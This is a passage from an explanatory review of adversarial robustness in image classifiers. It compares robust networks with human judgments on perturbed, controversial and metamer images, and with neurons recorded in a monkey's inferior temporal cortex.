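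Reaching the human figure with current methods would be impractical, whatever the exact ceiling is. By their estimate, it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their own network needed. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024.

Progress since then has been slow, as the formula predicts. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, which also got 95.76% of untouched pictures right. The best figures on RobustBench that Bunzel lists for July 2026 are these:

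| Pictures | l∞ budget | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network has the same WideResNet design and size as the one from 2024, and its robust accuracy is about a point and a half higher after two years. If as many of its attacked images are invalid as before, invalid images now make up about 29% of its errors instead of 28%. Nobody has tested this, but the share should rise as networks improve, because training can remove real mistakes but can't make an invalid image clear.

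No one has sorted the errors on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet in the same way, and the proportions found on CIFAR-10 may not hold for them. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, so a small change can more easily turn an image of one class into an image of another. On ImageNet, each pixel value may change by only half as much, and the objects are much more detailed, so a change is less likely to make an image ambiguous. Most ImageNet errors are probably real mistakes.

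### When people change their answer and the network doesn't

Robust accuracy also misses the opposite mistake. If an attack turns a 3 into a 5 and the network still answers 3, the test counts the answer as correct. Tramèr and colleagues made such images from MNIST handwritten digits. Researchers often use an l∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about ten times the budget for CIFAR-10.

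Their program, which did not use a network, found the most similar training digit of another class for each test digit, allowing small shifts and rotations. It then moved the test digit as far towards the other one as possible within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

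| Budget | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

People judged the untouched digits reliably. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then gave the relabelled digits to several networks. For changes of up to 0.3, a standard network agreed with people's new labels on 33% of the digits, and an adversarially trained network agreed on none. Networks trained against larger changes agreed with people less. The clearest case is a network with a mathematical proof that no change of up to 0.4 could alter its answer on 87% of the test digits. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by up to 0.4, this network matched the original label for 96% but the human label for only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people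 for 12%.

The proof correctly guarantees that the answer stays the same, but at a budget of 0.4 that answer is often wrong.

A network can learn to ignore changes that people see and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how researchers prepare such datasets. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so features that have little to do with a digit's identity can predict it. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and it remains one after a change of 0.4 per pixel. A network can rely on such features and do well on ordinary tests because the test digits were cleaned in the same way. Rotating and shifting the training digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the standard network.

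The results on digits don't show whether this also happens at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, because the budget for digits is so much larger. Tramèr and colleagues point to earlier work in which people misjudged CIFAR-10 pictures after changes of 25/255, and warn that defences built for 32/255 may already be too stable. Bartoldson and colleagues give one example at 8/255. They ran their ten-step training attack on a test picture of a horse, and the result could pass for either a horse or a dog. Training on a picture like this would push a network to answer "horse". They suggest leaving such pictures out of both training and testing. It is not known how common these pictures are.

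The two studies imply opposite corrections to robust accuracy. Invalid images among a network's errors make the score too low, while invalid images among its successes make it too high. Only the first effect has been measured at 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding the right measure of distance is as hard as solving the recognition problem itself. If a measure put every picture of a horse closer to other horses than to anything else, and did the same for every other class, a program could classify any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

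### Real classes lie further apart than the budget

A finding by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* seems to contradict all this. They measured the l∞ distance between every training picture and the nearest training picture of another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, almost seven times the perturbation budget of 0.031. In photographs of house numbers it was 0.094, after they removed three faulty pictures. In a set of ImageNet animals it was 0.180, against a budget of 0.005, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

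They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever the classes are at least twice the budget apart. This classifier measures how far a picture is from the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If an attacker moves a picture of a horse by up to 0.031, and no dog lies within 0.212 of any horse, the altered picture is at most 0.031 from a horse and at least 0.181 from every dog, so the classifier still labels it a horse.

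There are several reasons why an attack with a budget of 0.031 can produce a picture halfway between a horse and a dog, even though real images of the two are that far apart.

The distances are only between images in the dataset. CIFAR-10 may have no picture of a dog that looks almost exactly like a certain horse because such photographs are rare, but an attack can create one. Yang and colleagues similarly say that their measurements concern actual data and don't prove perfect accuracy for every image that could occur.

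The l∞ distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Two photographs of the same horse, taken a moment apart, can be more than 0.212 apart because of a single pixel at the edge of an ear. A large l∞ distance between two photographs therefore does not show that it takes a large l∞ change to make people see one animal as another.

The last reason is that the perfect classifier, by design, gives the original label to every picture within the budget. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, the classifier still labels it "horse". It would score 100% on the benchmark but label every such picture differently from people, as the network with the proof did on the altered digits. So the theorem and the 727 invalid pictures are compatible. Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that perfect robustness is impossible holds only for a network that classifies pictures roughly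 as people do.

The proof assumes a complete list of everything that counts as a horse, so it doesn't show that anyone could train the perfect classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that, for a training set of any given size, there are problems on which every learning method averages less than 51% robust accuracy, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn. The theorem shows that a robust classifier can exist even when the training data isn't enough to find it, but not that classifying photographs is such a problem.

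Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that most of the real mistakes come from a failure to generalize. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.51% of attacked test images. It had learned to resist attacks on the training images, perhaps partly by memorizing them, and this robustness did not carry over to new ones. Ambiguity can't explain a gap of 50 points, because attacks can make training images ambiguous too. The much larger training sets of recent years have narrowed the gap, which is also consistent with a failure to generalize.

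### What people notice at each budget

Researchers often describe the standard budgets as invisible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested this in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* with 330 people recruited online. Each person saw ten photographs of birds, at 224 by 224 pixels, in five versions: untouched, and attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They said whether each of the 50 images had been altered.

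People almost always missed changes of 1/255. They spotted most changes of 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget, and more than 80% of changes of 8/255.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday life, because participants knew they were looking for alterations, had seen examples of a strong and a weak one, and saw the same bird several times. Still, the results show that a picture at the edge of the budget can look different from the original.

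People can notice a change without seeing a different class, though. For example, a photograph of a sparrow that has become grainy can still look like a sparrow. Participants in the bird study were not asked what the pictures showed, so we can't tell from it how many were invalid. Large changes to CIFAR-10 pictures are probably visible too, but Redgrave and Czajka did not test pictures that small.

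### Has anyone repeated the check?

Nobody seems to have published a larger human check of errors inside the standard budgets since 2024. The closest is a lecture in November 2024 where Fort showed the audience two CIFAR-100 pictures that had fooled his multi-scale defence within 8/255. The defence had classified a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, and the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, largely agreed with it. The pictures show that such cases exist, but Fort picked them himself, so they don't show how common such cases are. The short list matters too, since Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with machines can depend heavily on the answers they can choose from.

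Other recent human studies cover different attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs covered with geometric patterns and scored above 93% at every level of difficulty. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides 3,000 ImageNet photographs and a procedure for having people judge attacks that have no fixed budget. Unlike the standard robustness tests, it leaves out photographs that show several ImageNet objects, because a network that names the second object has made no mistake.

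A better check would show each of 500 errors of a current network to twenty strangers, who could also answer "I can't tell". This would take 10,000 answers, less than a tenth of what Wei and colleagues collected for their digits. Adding 500 attacked pictures on which the network kept its answer would show how often it should have changed it.

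## Do robust networks classify unusual images as people do?

The attacks in robustness tests change a photograph only slightly, but people can also recognize line drawings, silhouettes and distorted pictures. Researchers have compared people with networks on sketches, degraded photographs, images built so that two networks classify them differently, and images that a network treats as the same but people do not. On most of these tests, robust networks come closer to people than standard ones do, but the gap is still large, and making a robust network more robust does little to close it.

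### What robust training leaves open

Suppose that all images lay along a line, with a photograph of a dog at 0 and a photograph of a cat at 10. Robust training with a budget of 1 teaches a network to answer "dog" up to 1 and "cat" from 9 onwards. The loss is the same wherever between 1 and 9 the network switches from "dog" to "cat". One network might switch at 2 and another at 8. Both would be perfectly accurate and robust, yet they would disagree about every image between 2 and 8.

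Adversarial training leaves most of the distance between two real pictures unconstrained, because the usual perturbation budget for ImageNet is less than a twentieth of the typical distance between them.

Training covers a tiny share of all possible images. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, each of an image's 3,072 values can vary within a window about 6% as wide as its full range. The allowed variations of one training image therefore make up about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of all possible images, and even 500 million training images would cover almost none of them. Most of the remaining images look like static, but they also include sketches and odd-looking animals.

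Robust training indirectly affects how a network classifies unusual images, because the network applies what it learned from photographs to all other images. The loss does not measure whether the network generalizes as people do, so only experiments can show whether it does.

### Sketches, silhouettes and degraded photographs

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, showed 90 people in a laboratory 17 kinds of unusual image, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise, low contrast or a rotation. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and people chose one of 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues gave the same images to 52 networks, including five ResNet-50s with l2 training budgets from 0 to 5.

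These five networks coped worse with random degradations when they were trained with a larger perturbation budget. Rotating the images by 90 degrees reduced their accuracy by 50%. The networks that did best were trained on far more images, without adversarial training, and the best of them outperformed people on most of the 17 tests.

Robust networks did better on shape bias. This test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 0.96. Among the five ResNet-50s, shape bias rose with every increase in the training budget, and the most robust ones scored higher than nearly all the other networks. This agrees with earlier work, including *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust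 ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020).

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares an adversarially trained network with networks whose training pictures imitate the way human vision develops. The adversarially trained network had a lower shape bias than the developmentally trained networks and was well below the human range. Like a standard network, it grouped pictures mainly by the type of scene, while the developmentally trained networks grouped them by the shape of the object.

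Shape bias is also an imperfect measure. It ignores answers that match neither a picture's shape nor its texture, so a network can score highly by classifying a few pictures by shape and giving such answers for the rest. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, raised a network's shape bias without retraining it, by blurring the test pictures. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves the outline. More robust networks tend to rely on coarser detail, so part of their higher shape bias may come from being insensitive to texture.

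A stricter comparison asks whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images. Two good classifiers will agree on most images by chance, so researchers use a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Here o is the share of images that a person and a network both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If each is right 80% of the time, e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If o is 0.84, κ is 0.5. A κ of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they make mistakes on exactly the same images.

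Geirhos and colleagues found that the robust networks made much the same mistakes on sketches as the standard ones, while people's mistakes resembled those of other people. They suspect that the networks' mistakes are similar because flexible networks trained on the same pictures can find the same shortcuts. Two networks of different designs, both trained on ImageNet, had a κ of 0.74 on sketches, but two networks of the same design, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version with altered textures, had a κ of only 0.44.

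Networks with more shape bias also make mistakes more like people's, at least on the pictures that combine two objects. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared four networks with people, κ rose from 0.066 for the network with the lowest shape bias (20.5%) to 0.195 for the one with the highest (81.4%), which is still far from 1.

κ is computed only from whether each answer was right, so a network can have a high κ with people and still give different wrong answers. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) compares which classes people and networks mistake for which others. The class that attracted the most wrong answers was more consistent across kinds of distortion for people (0.73) than for networks (0.21 to 0.46). Even the networks with the most human-like error consistency confused classes in different patterns from people.

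### Images that make two networks disagree

If two networks agree on almost every sketch and photograph, those images can't show which is more like a person. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, therefore searched for images on which two networks confidently give different answers. To get an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of a score:

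$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(7\mid x),\; 1-p_A(3\mid x),\; p_B(3\mid x),\; 1-p_B(7\mid x)\,\}$$

The minimum is close to 1 only if all four terms are, so A must assign a high probability to 7 and a low probability to 3, and B must do the reverse. Golan and colleagues generally kept images that scored at least 0.75.

Two networks classify a controversial image differently, so at least one of them must be wrong, and people's answers show which. These images have no original label that could stop being correct, so they avoid the problem of invalid images.

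Golan and colleagues ran the test on nine MNIST models with 30 people and on seven CIFAR-10 models with 60 people. People rated how likely each class was to be present, so they could indicate that an image showed nothing. The researchers then correlated each person's ratings with each model's probabilities.

Controversial images are made so that two networks classify them differently. When both were standard CIFAR-10 networks, people saw no recognizable object in the images. When one network was standard and the other adversarially trained, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. A joint energy-based model, which Grathwohl and colleagues had trained both to classify pictures and to model what pictures look like, predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by the two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial images alone, it was not significantly better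 than those two networks.

Robustly trained networks did less well on digits. The best model was purely generative, with a separate model of what each digit looks like. The network with l2 adversarial training came fourth, and the one with l∞ training was among the significantly worse models. No model on either task predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of other people did. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet did best, so the ranking depends on the images shown.

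The method worked less well for comparing two robust networks, because the images were often unrecognizable. Confidently classifying an unrecognizable image is clearly a fault, but it reveals little about where a network's boundary between dogs and cats lies.

### Where current robust networks part from people

Reznik and colleagues solved this problem by searching only among the outputs of the image generator BigGAN. The search adjusted 128 numbers that determine the details of the picture and two that set the mix of two classes. In each round it tried 22 candidates and moved towards those on which the two networks disagreed most confidently. The search used no gradients, so misleading gradients in a network could not misdirect it.

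The experiment used four ImageNet networks, adversarially trained with l∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, and eight classes, including golden retriever, lion, race car and container ship. There were three images for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 in total. Every image contained something object-like, though some were hard to describe.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two networks' answers without a time limit and rating their confidence. Ten people judged each image.

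| Network | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Agreement with people on images aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |

A person's choice matched the majority vote of the other nine people 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45.3 to 54.5% of the time.

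Part of this result follows from the design. People had to choose one of the two networks' answers, so agreement with the two networks in a pair adds up to 100%, and the average across all four networks has to be 50%. But the design doesn't require each network to be near 50%. In the line example, a person who switches from "dog" to "cat" at 5 would side equally often with the networks that switch at 2 and at 8. If one network also switched at 5, the person would side with it on every disputed image.

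Reznik and colleagues used a simulation to confirm that any network drawing its boundaries where people do would have stood out clearly. They took each of the four networks in turn, treated its predictions as people's true preferences, added enough random variation to match the real disagreement between participants, and generated answers for 60 simulated people. The network that supplied the preferences agreed with 85.5 to 87.9% of the answers on images aimed at it. None of the four networks stood out in this way with the real participants.

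Even two almost human networks would each match people on about half of the few images on which they disagreed, so the figures near 50% do not show how far the networks are from people. Agreement on images that did not target a network is better evidence. Each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0% of the time on images aimed at the other three.

Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust networks from RobustBench that had not been used to make the images. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these networks agreed 67.2% of the time, about as often as a network agreed with a person.

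Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more with people, and neither did those with more parameters or higher accuracy on ordinary photographs. With so few networks, only a strong relationship would be detectable, but the result gives no reason to expect that networks ranked higher on RobustBench classify unusual images more as people do.

The experiment has limits. The search picked images on which robust networks disagree, so 67% is not an estimate of how often these networks match people on unusual images in general. People also couldn't answer "neither". All 21 networks were robust, so the results don't show how well standard networks would do. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that they would do worse.

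The findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues, who changed people's answers by attacking a robust network. A network can rely on many of the features that people use and still weigh them differently. An attack towards one class adds many of these shared features. A search for disagreement finds the images where the different weights lead to different answers.

### Different images that a network treats as the same

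Two mixtures of light can look the same colour even though they contain different wavelengths. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activity in some layer of a network as a given photograph does. Later layers receive only that activity as input, so the network also classifies both images the same way.

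Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs. For each one, they started from random noise and adjusted it over 24,000 gradient steps until the chosen layer of the network responded to it as it did to the photograph. If the network ignores only the differences that people also ignore when recognizing objects, people should still recognize the object in the metamer. The researchers showed the metamers for 300 milliseconds each to about 20 people per experiment, who chose among 16 categories.

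People easily recognized metamers from the early layers of standard networks, partly because these closely resembled the photograph. Recognition fell layer by layer and was close to guessing by the final layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on pictures with altered textures. Training on altered textures raises shape bias, so a more human-like shape bias does not make metamers from the late layers recognizable.

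Late-layer metamers from all five adversarially trained networks that Feather and colleagues first tested were significantly easier for people to recognize than those from standard networks. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this benefit. People still recognized the metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than ordinary photographs, and having only 16 answers to choose from probably raised their scores.

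An easier test gave a much larger difference. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues asked people whether such an image looked more like the original photograph or the noise it started from. People chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for a robust ResNet-50 and 5.3% of the time for a standard one.

The robust network's results depend on how researchers search for the images. When Nanda and colleagues added a term that pushed each image away from the photograph while keeping the network's response the same, the robust network's score fell from 51% to 14%. The score and the added term both used LPIPS, the automatic similarity measure, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The result still suggests that even a robust network treats some very different-looking images as the same, and that searches starting from noise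 don't usually find the worst ones.

Feather and colleagues also tested whether more robust networks have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust networks, the rank correlation was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between the standard and robust groups. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. They also compared two about equally robust networks, one that blurred its internal signals before shrinking them and one with a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The blurring network's metamers were much easier to recognize.

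To find out whether all networks share these faults, Feather and colleagues gave each network's metamers to the others. The other networks generally failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 layers of the various networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized.

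Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. Similarly, Reznik and colleagues found that a robust network did much worse on images aimed at it than on images aimed at other networks. People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can search for them in the same way, because that would require a complete record of a person's brain activity. Feather and colleagues doubt that these faults are unavoidable in networks, since changes to training and design reduced them.

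### How many images a network accepts as a cat

A metamer has to match one photograph. Salvatore and colleagues studied a larger set, all the images that a network assigns to a class with a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient of the class probability until it passed 90%. They then estimated how many independent directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

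$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here λⱼ is the variance of the samples along the j-th direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, d is 3. If most of the variation is along one direction, d is close to 1.

Natural CIFAR-10 pictures of one class had a participation ratio of about 10, which is an estimate of their dimension. The images that a standard network accepted as members of a class had a ratio of about 3,060, out of a maximum of 3,072. For the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower ratio, although nobody had trained the networks to lower it. A second estimate of the dimension gave the same ordering.

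The samples usually looked like noise, even for robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues found recognizable samples only for a few classes with a low ratio.

| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Classes with recognizable samples | Participation ratio of those classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (standard) | None | – |
| 43.21% | None | – |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307, 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133, 80 |

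For the network that resists attacks on 43.21% of the test pictures, the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Despite that robustness, following its gradient from noise did not produce anything a person would recognize.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the size of these sets explains adversarial examples. If the images a network classifies as cats fill nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog lies close to one of them. They worked out a simple case in which the images assigned to a class form a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional image space. When the ellipsoid is wide, the expected squared l2 distance from a random image to it is about (D − d)/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers between 0 and 1.

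With D = 3,072, this gives a distance of about 1.4 for d = 3,060, 21.7 for d = 250 and 22.6 for d = 10. Reducing the dimension from 3,060 to 250 therefore achieves nearly all the available distance, but the network still accepts vastly more images than people would. This simplified model suggests how a network could become hard to attack long before the images it labels as cats resemble those a person would.

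The measured dimensions depend partly on how the images were sampled. Sampling stops as soon as the network is confident enough, and a standard network reaches that point after only a small change to a noise image. Its samples are therefore still mostly the original noise, which varies in every direction. The 90% threshold also excludes many real pictures for robust networks, which typically give 60 to 70% probability to test pictures they classify correctly. The relationship between dimension and robustness across 18 networks doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

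The problem also occurs with larger images. A standard ImageNet network had a ratio above 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural pictures. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had a ratio above 135,000 even when the text was a string of random letters. Among robust ImageNet networks, too, those with higher robust accuracy had lower ratios, and their samples began to show recognizable textures and parts of objects.

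### Would learning what images look like help?

A standard classifier learns only to separate its classes, so its training doesn't teach it to reject an image that belongs to none of them. A generative classifier learns what each class looks like and chooses the class under which an image is most probable. It can use this knowledge even on images far from the training photographs, and the generative models did best in Golan and colleagues' experiments. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying the approach on ImageNet, where nobody has yet tested such classifiers on controversial images.

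*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) applies Geirhos and colleagues' tests on other unusual images to image generators used as classifiers. One of them, Imagen, had a shape bias of 0.99 and an error consistency with people of 0.31, the highest at the time.

Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation for most of Imagen's advantage, which is that it shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and so removes fine detail. Shrinking the pictures in the same way raised an ordinary CLIP classifier's error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35. A Gaussian blur raised it to 0.37, which halved the remaining gap to the consistency between people. The best blur roughly matched the way human vision filters out fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. Much of the apparent benefit of learning to generate pictures therefore came from a change to the input that any classifier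 can use.

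## Are neurons in the monkey brain as easy to perturb as robust networks?

The comparisons so far have relied on what people report seeing. Electrodes in a monkey's brain allow a more direct comparison, because an attacker can try to change a neuron's measured response to a picture, just as they can with a unit in a network. In a 2022 experiment that measured both on the same scale, recording sites in one monkey's brain were about ten times harder to perturb than units in a standard network, but slightly easier than units in robust ones. A later study used a robust network to steer several sites at once. Other studies found that pictures designed with robust networks control individual sites much better than pictures designed with standard ones.

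### Designing a picture for a neuron

The inferior temporal cortex, or IT, is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. Researchers implant small grids of electrodes there, and each electrode picks up electrical pulses, called spikes, from several neurons near its tip. They measure the response of each recording spot, or site, as the number of spikes per second shortly after a picture appears. Sites respond to different objects, so one that fires strongly for faces may fire weakly for cars, and another may do the reverse.

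Nobody can calculate a neuron's gradient, so researchers build a stand-in for the neuron. They show the monkey many pictures, run the same pictures through a network, and fit a weighted sum of one layer's activity to the responses of each site:

$$\hat r_i(x) = w_i \cdot h(x) + b_i$$

Here h(x) is the layer's activity for picture x, and w_i and b_i are the parameters fitted for site i. The predicted response is computed from the picture by ordinary arithmetic, so it has an input gradient. Researchers can then use gradient steps to search for a picture that should make the site fire more, and test it in the monkey's next session.

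In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used synthetic pictures to raise the activity of neurons in V4, an area midway along the visual pathway. They modelled between five and 40 neurons at a time. *Putting vision models to the test* (MIT News, 2019) reports that the pictures raised the chosen neurons' activity about 40% above its level for natural pictures. For most neurons, this caused little increase in the activity of nearby neurons. The model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to natural pictures, but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones, which did not look like natural objects.

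Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, point out that this and similar work used standard networks and let the pictures change almost without limit, so it could not show how small a change is enough. Guo, Lee and colleagues instead started from a robust network and limited the change to an l2 norm of at most 10.

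### Six days of attacks on one monkey

Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 IT sites in one monkey. Their stand-in was a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training with an l2 budget of 2, the network that had matched IT best in their preliminary tests. They linked one of its late layers to 21 outputs, one per site, and then repeated the same cycle each day:

1. For each site, the program took a set of photographs and searched for the small change to each one that would most alter the site's predicted response. One search tried to raise the response and another tried to lower it, and the program kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
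2. The monkey looked at the original and altered pictures in random order, each for 100 milliseconds. The researchers counted the spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each picture appeared.
3. They retrained the whole stand-in, including the network itself, on the responses to both kinds of picture.
4. They started again the next day with new photographs.

On the first day the links to the 21 sites were random, so the attacks contained no information about this monkey's brain. By the sixth day the stand-in had learned from about 100,000 recorded responses, and attacks of size 1 changed the sites' responses 2.7 times as much as they had on the second day. Random noise of the same size had a much smaller effect, as did moving the picture in a straight line towards one from another class.

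A session lasted about five hours, and an average of 25 minutes separated a photograph from its altered version. A neuron often responds less to a picture it has just responded to, but this is unlikely to explain the differences after such a long gap.

### How sensitive were the sites?

A spike rate and the activity of a network unit have different scales, so Guo and colleagues divided each by its own normal variation. The normalized sensitivity of site i to changes of size ε is

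$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \left| r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

Here r_i(x) is the site's response to picture x, and σ_i is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered pictures. If σ_i is 40 spikes per second and the best attack of a certain size changes the response by 60 on average, the sensitivity at that size is 1.5. The formula also applies to network units, and Guo and colleagues used it on the last layer before the classifier.

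On average, the attacks changed a unit's activity in a standard ResNet-50 by more than ten times its normal variation. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive. Units in two robust networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version, both trained with an l2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. All 21 sites responded more strongly as the attack grew from 1 to 10, so a few unusually fragile sites can't explain the average.

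The figure for the brain is a lower bound. The formula requires the worst possible change, but the researchers could only find the worst change for their stand-in, so they missed some of a site's sensitivity wherever the stand-in was wrong about that site. For the networks, they had exact gradients and took the best of 100 attacks on each unit, with 250 steps per attack, so the network figures should be close to the true maximum.

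The way Guo and colleagues handled noise also keeps their estimate of the brain's sensitivity low. Spike counts vary between showings, so recordings differ even when a change to the picture has no effect, and averaging absolute differences would overstate the sensitivity. They instead counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's stand-in had predicted, and negative if it went the other way. If the stand-in predicted a rise and the response fell by 10 spikes per second, that picture contributed −10 to the average.

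Better attacks on the same sites could therefore only widen the gap between those sites and the two robust networks. The evidence is still narrow because it comes from 21 sites in one monkey and two networks with the same training budget. A unit's sensitivity depends on that budget, so a network trained with a smaller one could easily have been more sensitive than the brain.

### Turning a weak response into a strong one

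Neuroscientists have long described IT neurons by the kinds of objects that excite them most. Guo and colleagues tested how stable these preferences are. For each site, they found which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes produced the strongest and weakest responses, then altered pictures from the weakest class to raise the response. One site fired most for pressure gauges and weakly for dogs.

Across 17 sites, an average change of 4.0 (standard deviation 1.6) raised the response to the level of the preferred class. With a change of 10, the sites fired at an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred class.

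A change of 4 is about as large as turning five pixels from black to white. It is smaller than the 6.1 that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows. It is also less than half of the 9 at which people began to name an attack's target in the 2023 experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo.

Even with a change of 10, the altered pictures usually did not look like the class that the site preferred. Following a robust network's gradient for a class score tends to add recognizable features, but following the gradient for one site's predicted response did not reliably do so. This fits the current view, which Guo and colleagues also mention, that single IT neurons are not simple detectors of one kind of object.

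Guo and colleagues tested whether people could see the changes by showing 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asking whether they were identical. People were right 51% of the time when one picture carried a change of size 1, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time when the two pictures were completely different, so they were paying attention.

The 51% applies only to changes of size 1, which already affected the sites measurably. Changes of 4 may well be visible, since people in Redgrave and Czajka's study spotted most changes of 4/255.

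### Does a fragile site mean fragile vision?

Guo and colleagues call their result an apparent paradox, because primate vision seems robust while the neurons behind it are easy to perturb. They offer two possible explanations. One is that primates' object recognition is not really robust. Repeated attacks on behaviour, refined in the same way as their attacks on neurons, might reveal this. The other is that some unknown mechanism corrects the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in the areas that read their signals.

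Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) replied in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that there is no paradox. The result is surprising only if a few neurons carry the information about an object's category, which neuroscientists call sparse coding. If the monkey still saw a dog when the pressure-gauge site fired strongly, many neurons together must carry that information. They add that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

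A simple calculation supports both halves of that claim. Suppose that 100 sites each respond more to dogs than to cats by one standard deviation, and that a later brain area averages them. The average differs between dogs and cats by the same amount. Suppose also that the sites' input gradients all have length G and are at right angles to one another. An image change of size ε can shift a single site by up to Gε, but the gradient of the average has length G/√100, so the same change can shift the average by only a tenth as much. Real neurons share some of their sensitivities, so averaging would add less robustness in a brain, but it requires no special mechanism.

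The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues shows the reverse. Each weak feature is very stable on its own, but a classifier that averages them still fails because the attacker shifts them all in the same direction.

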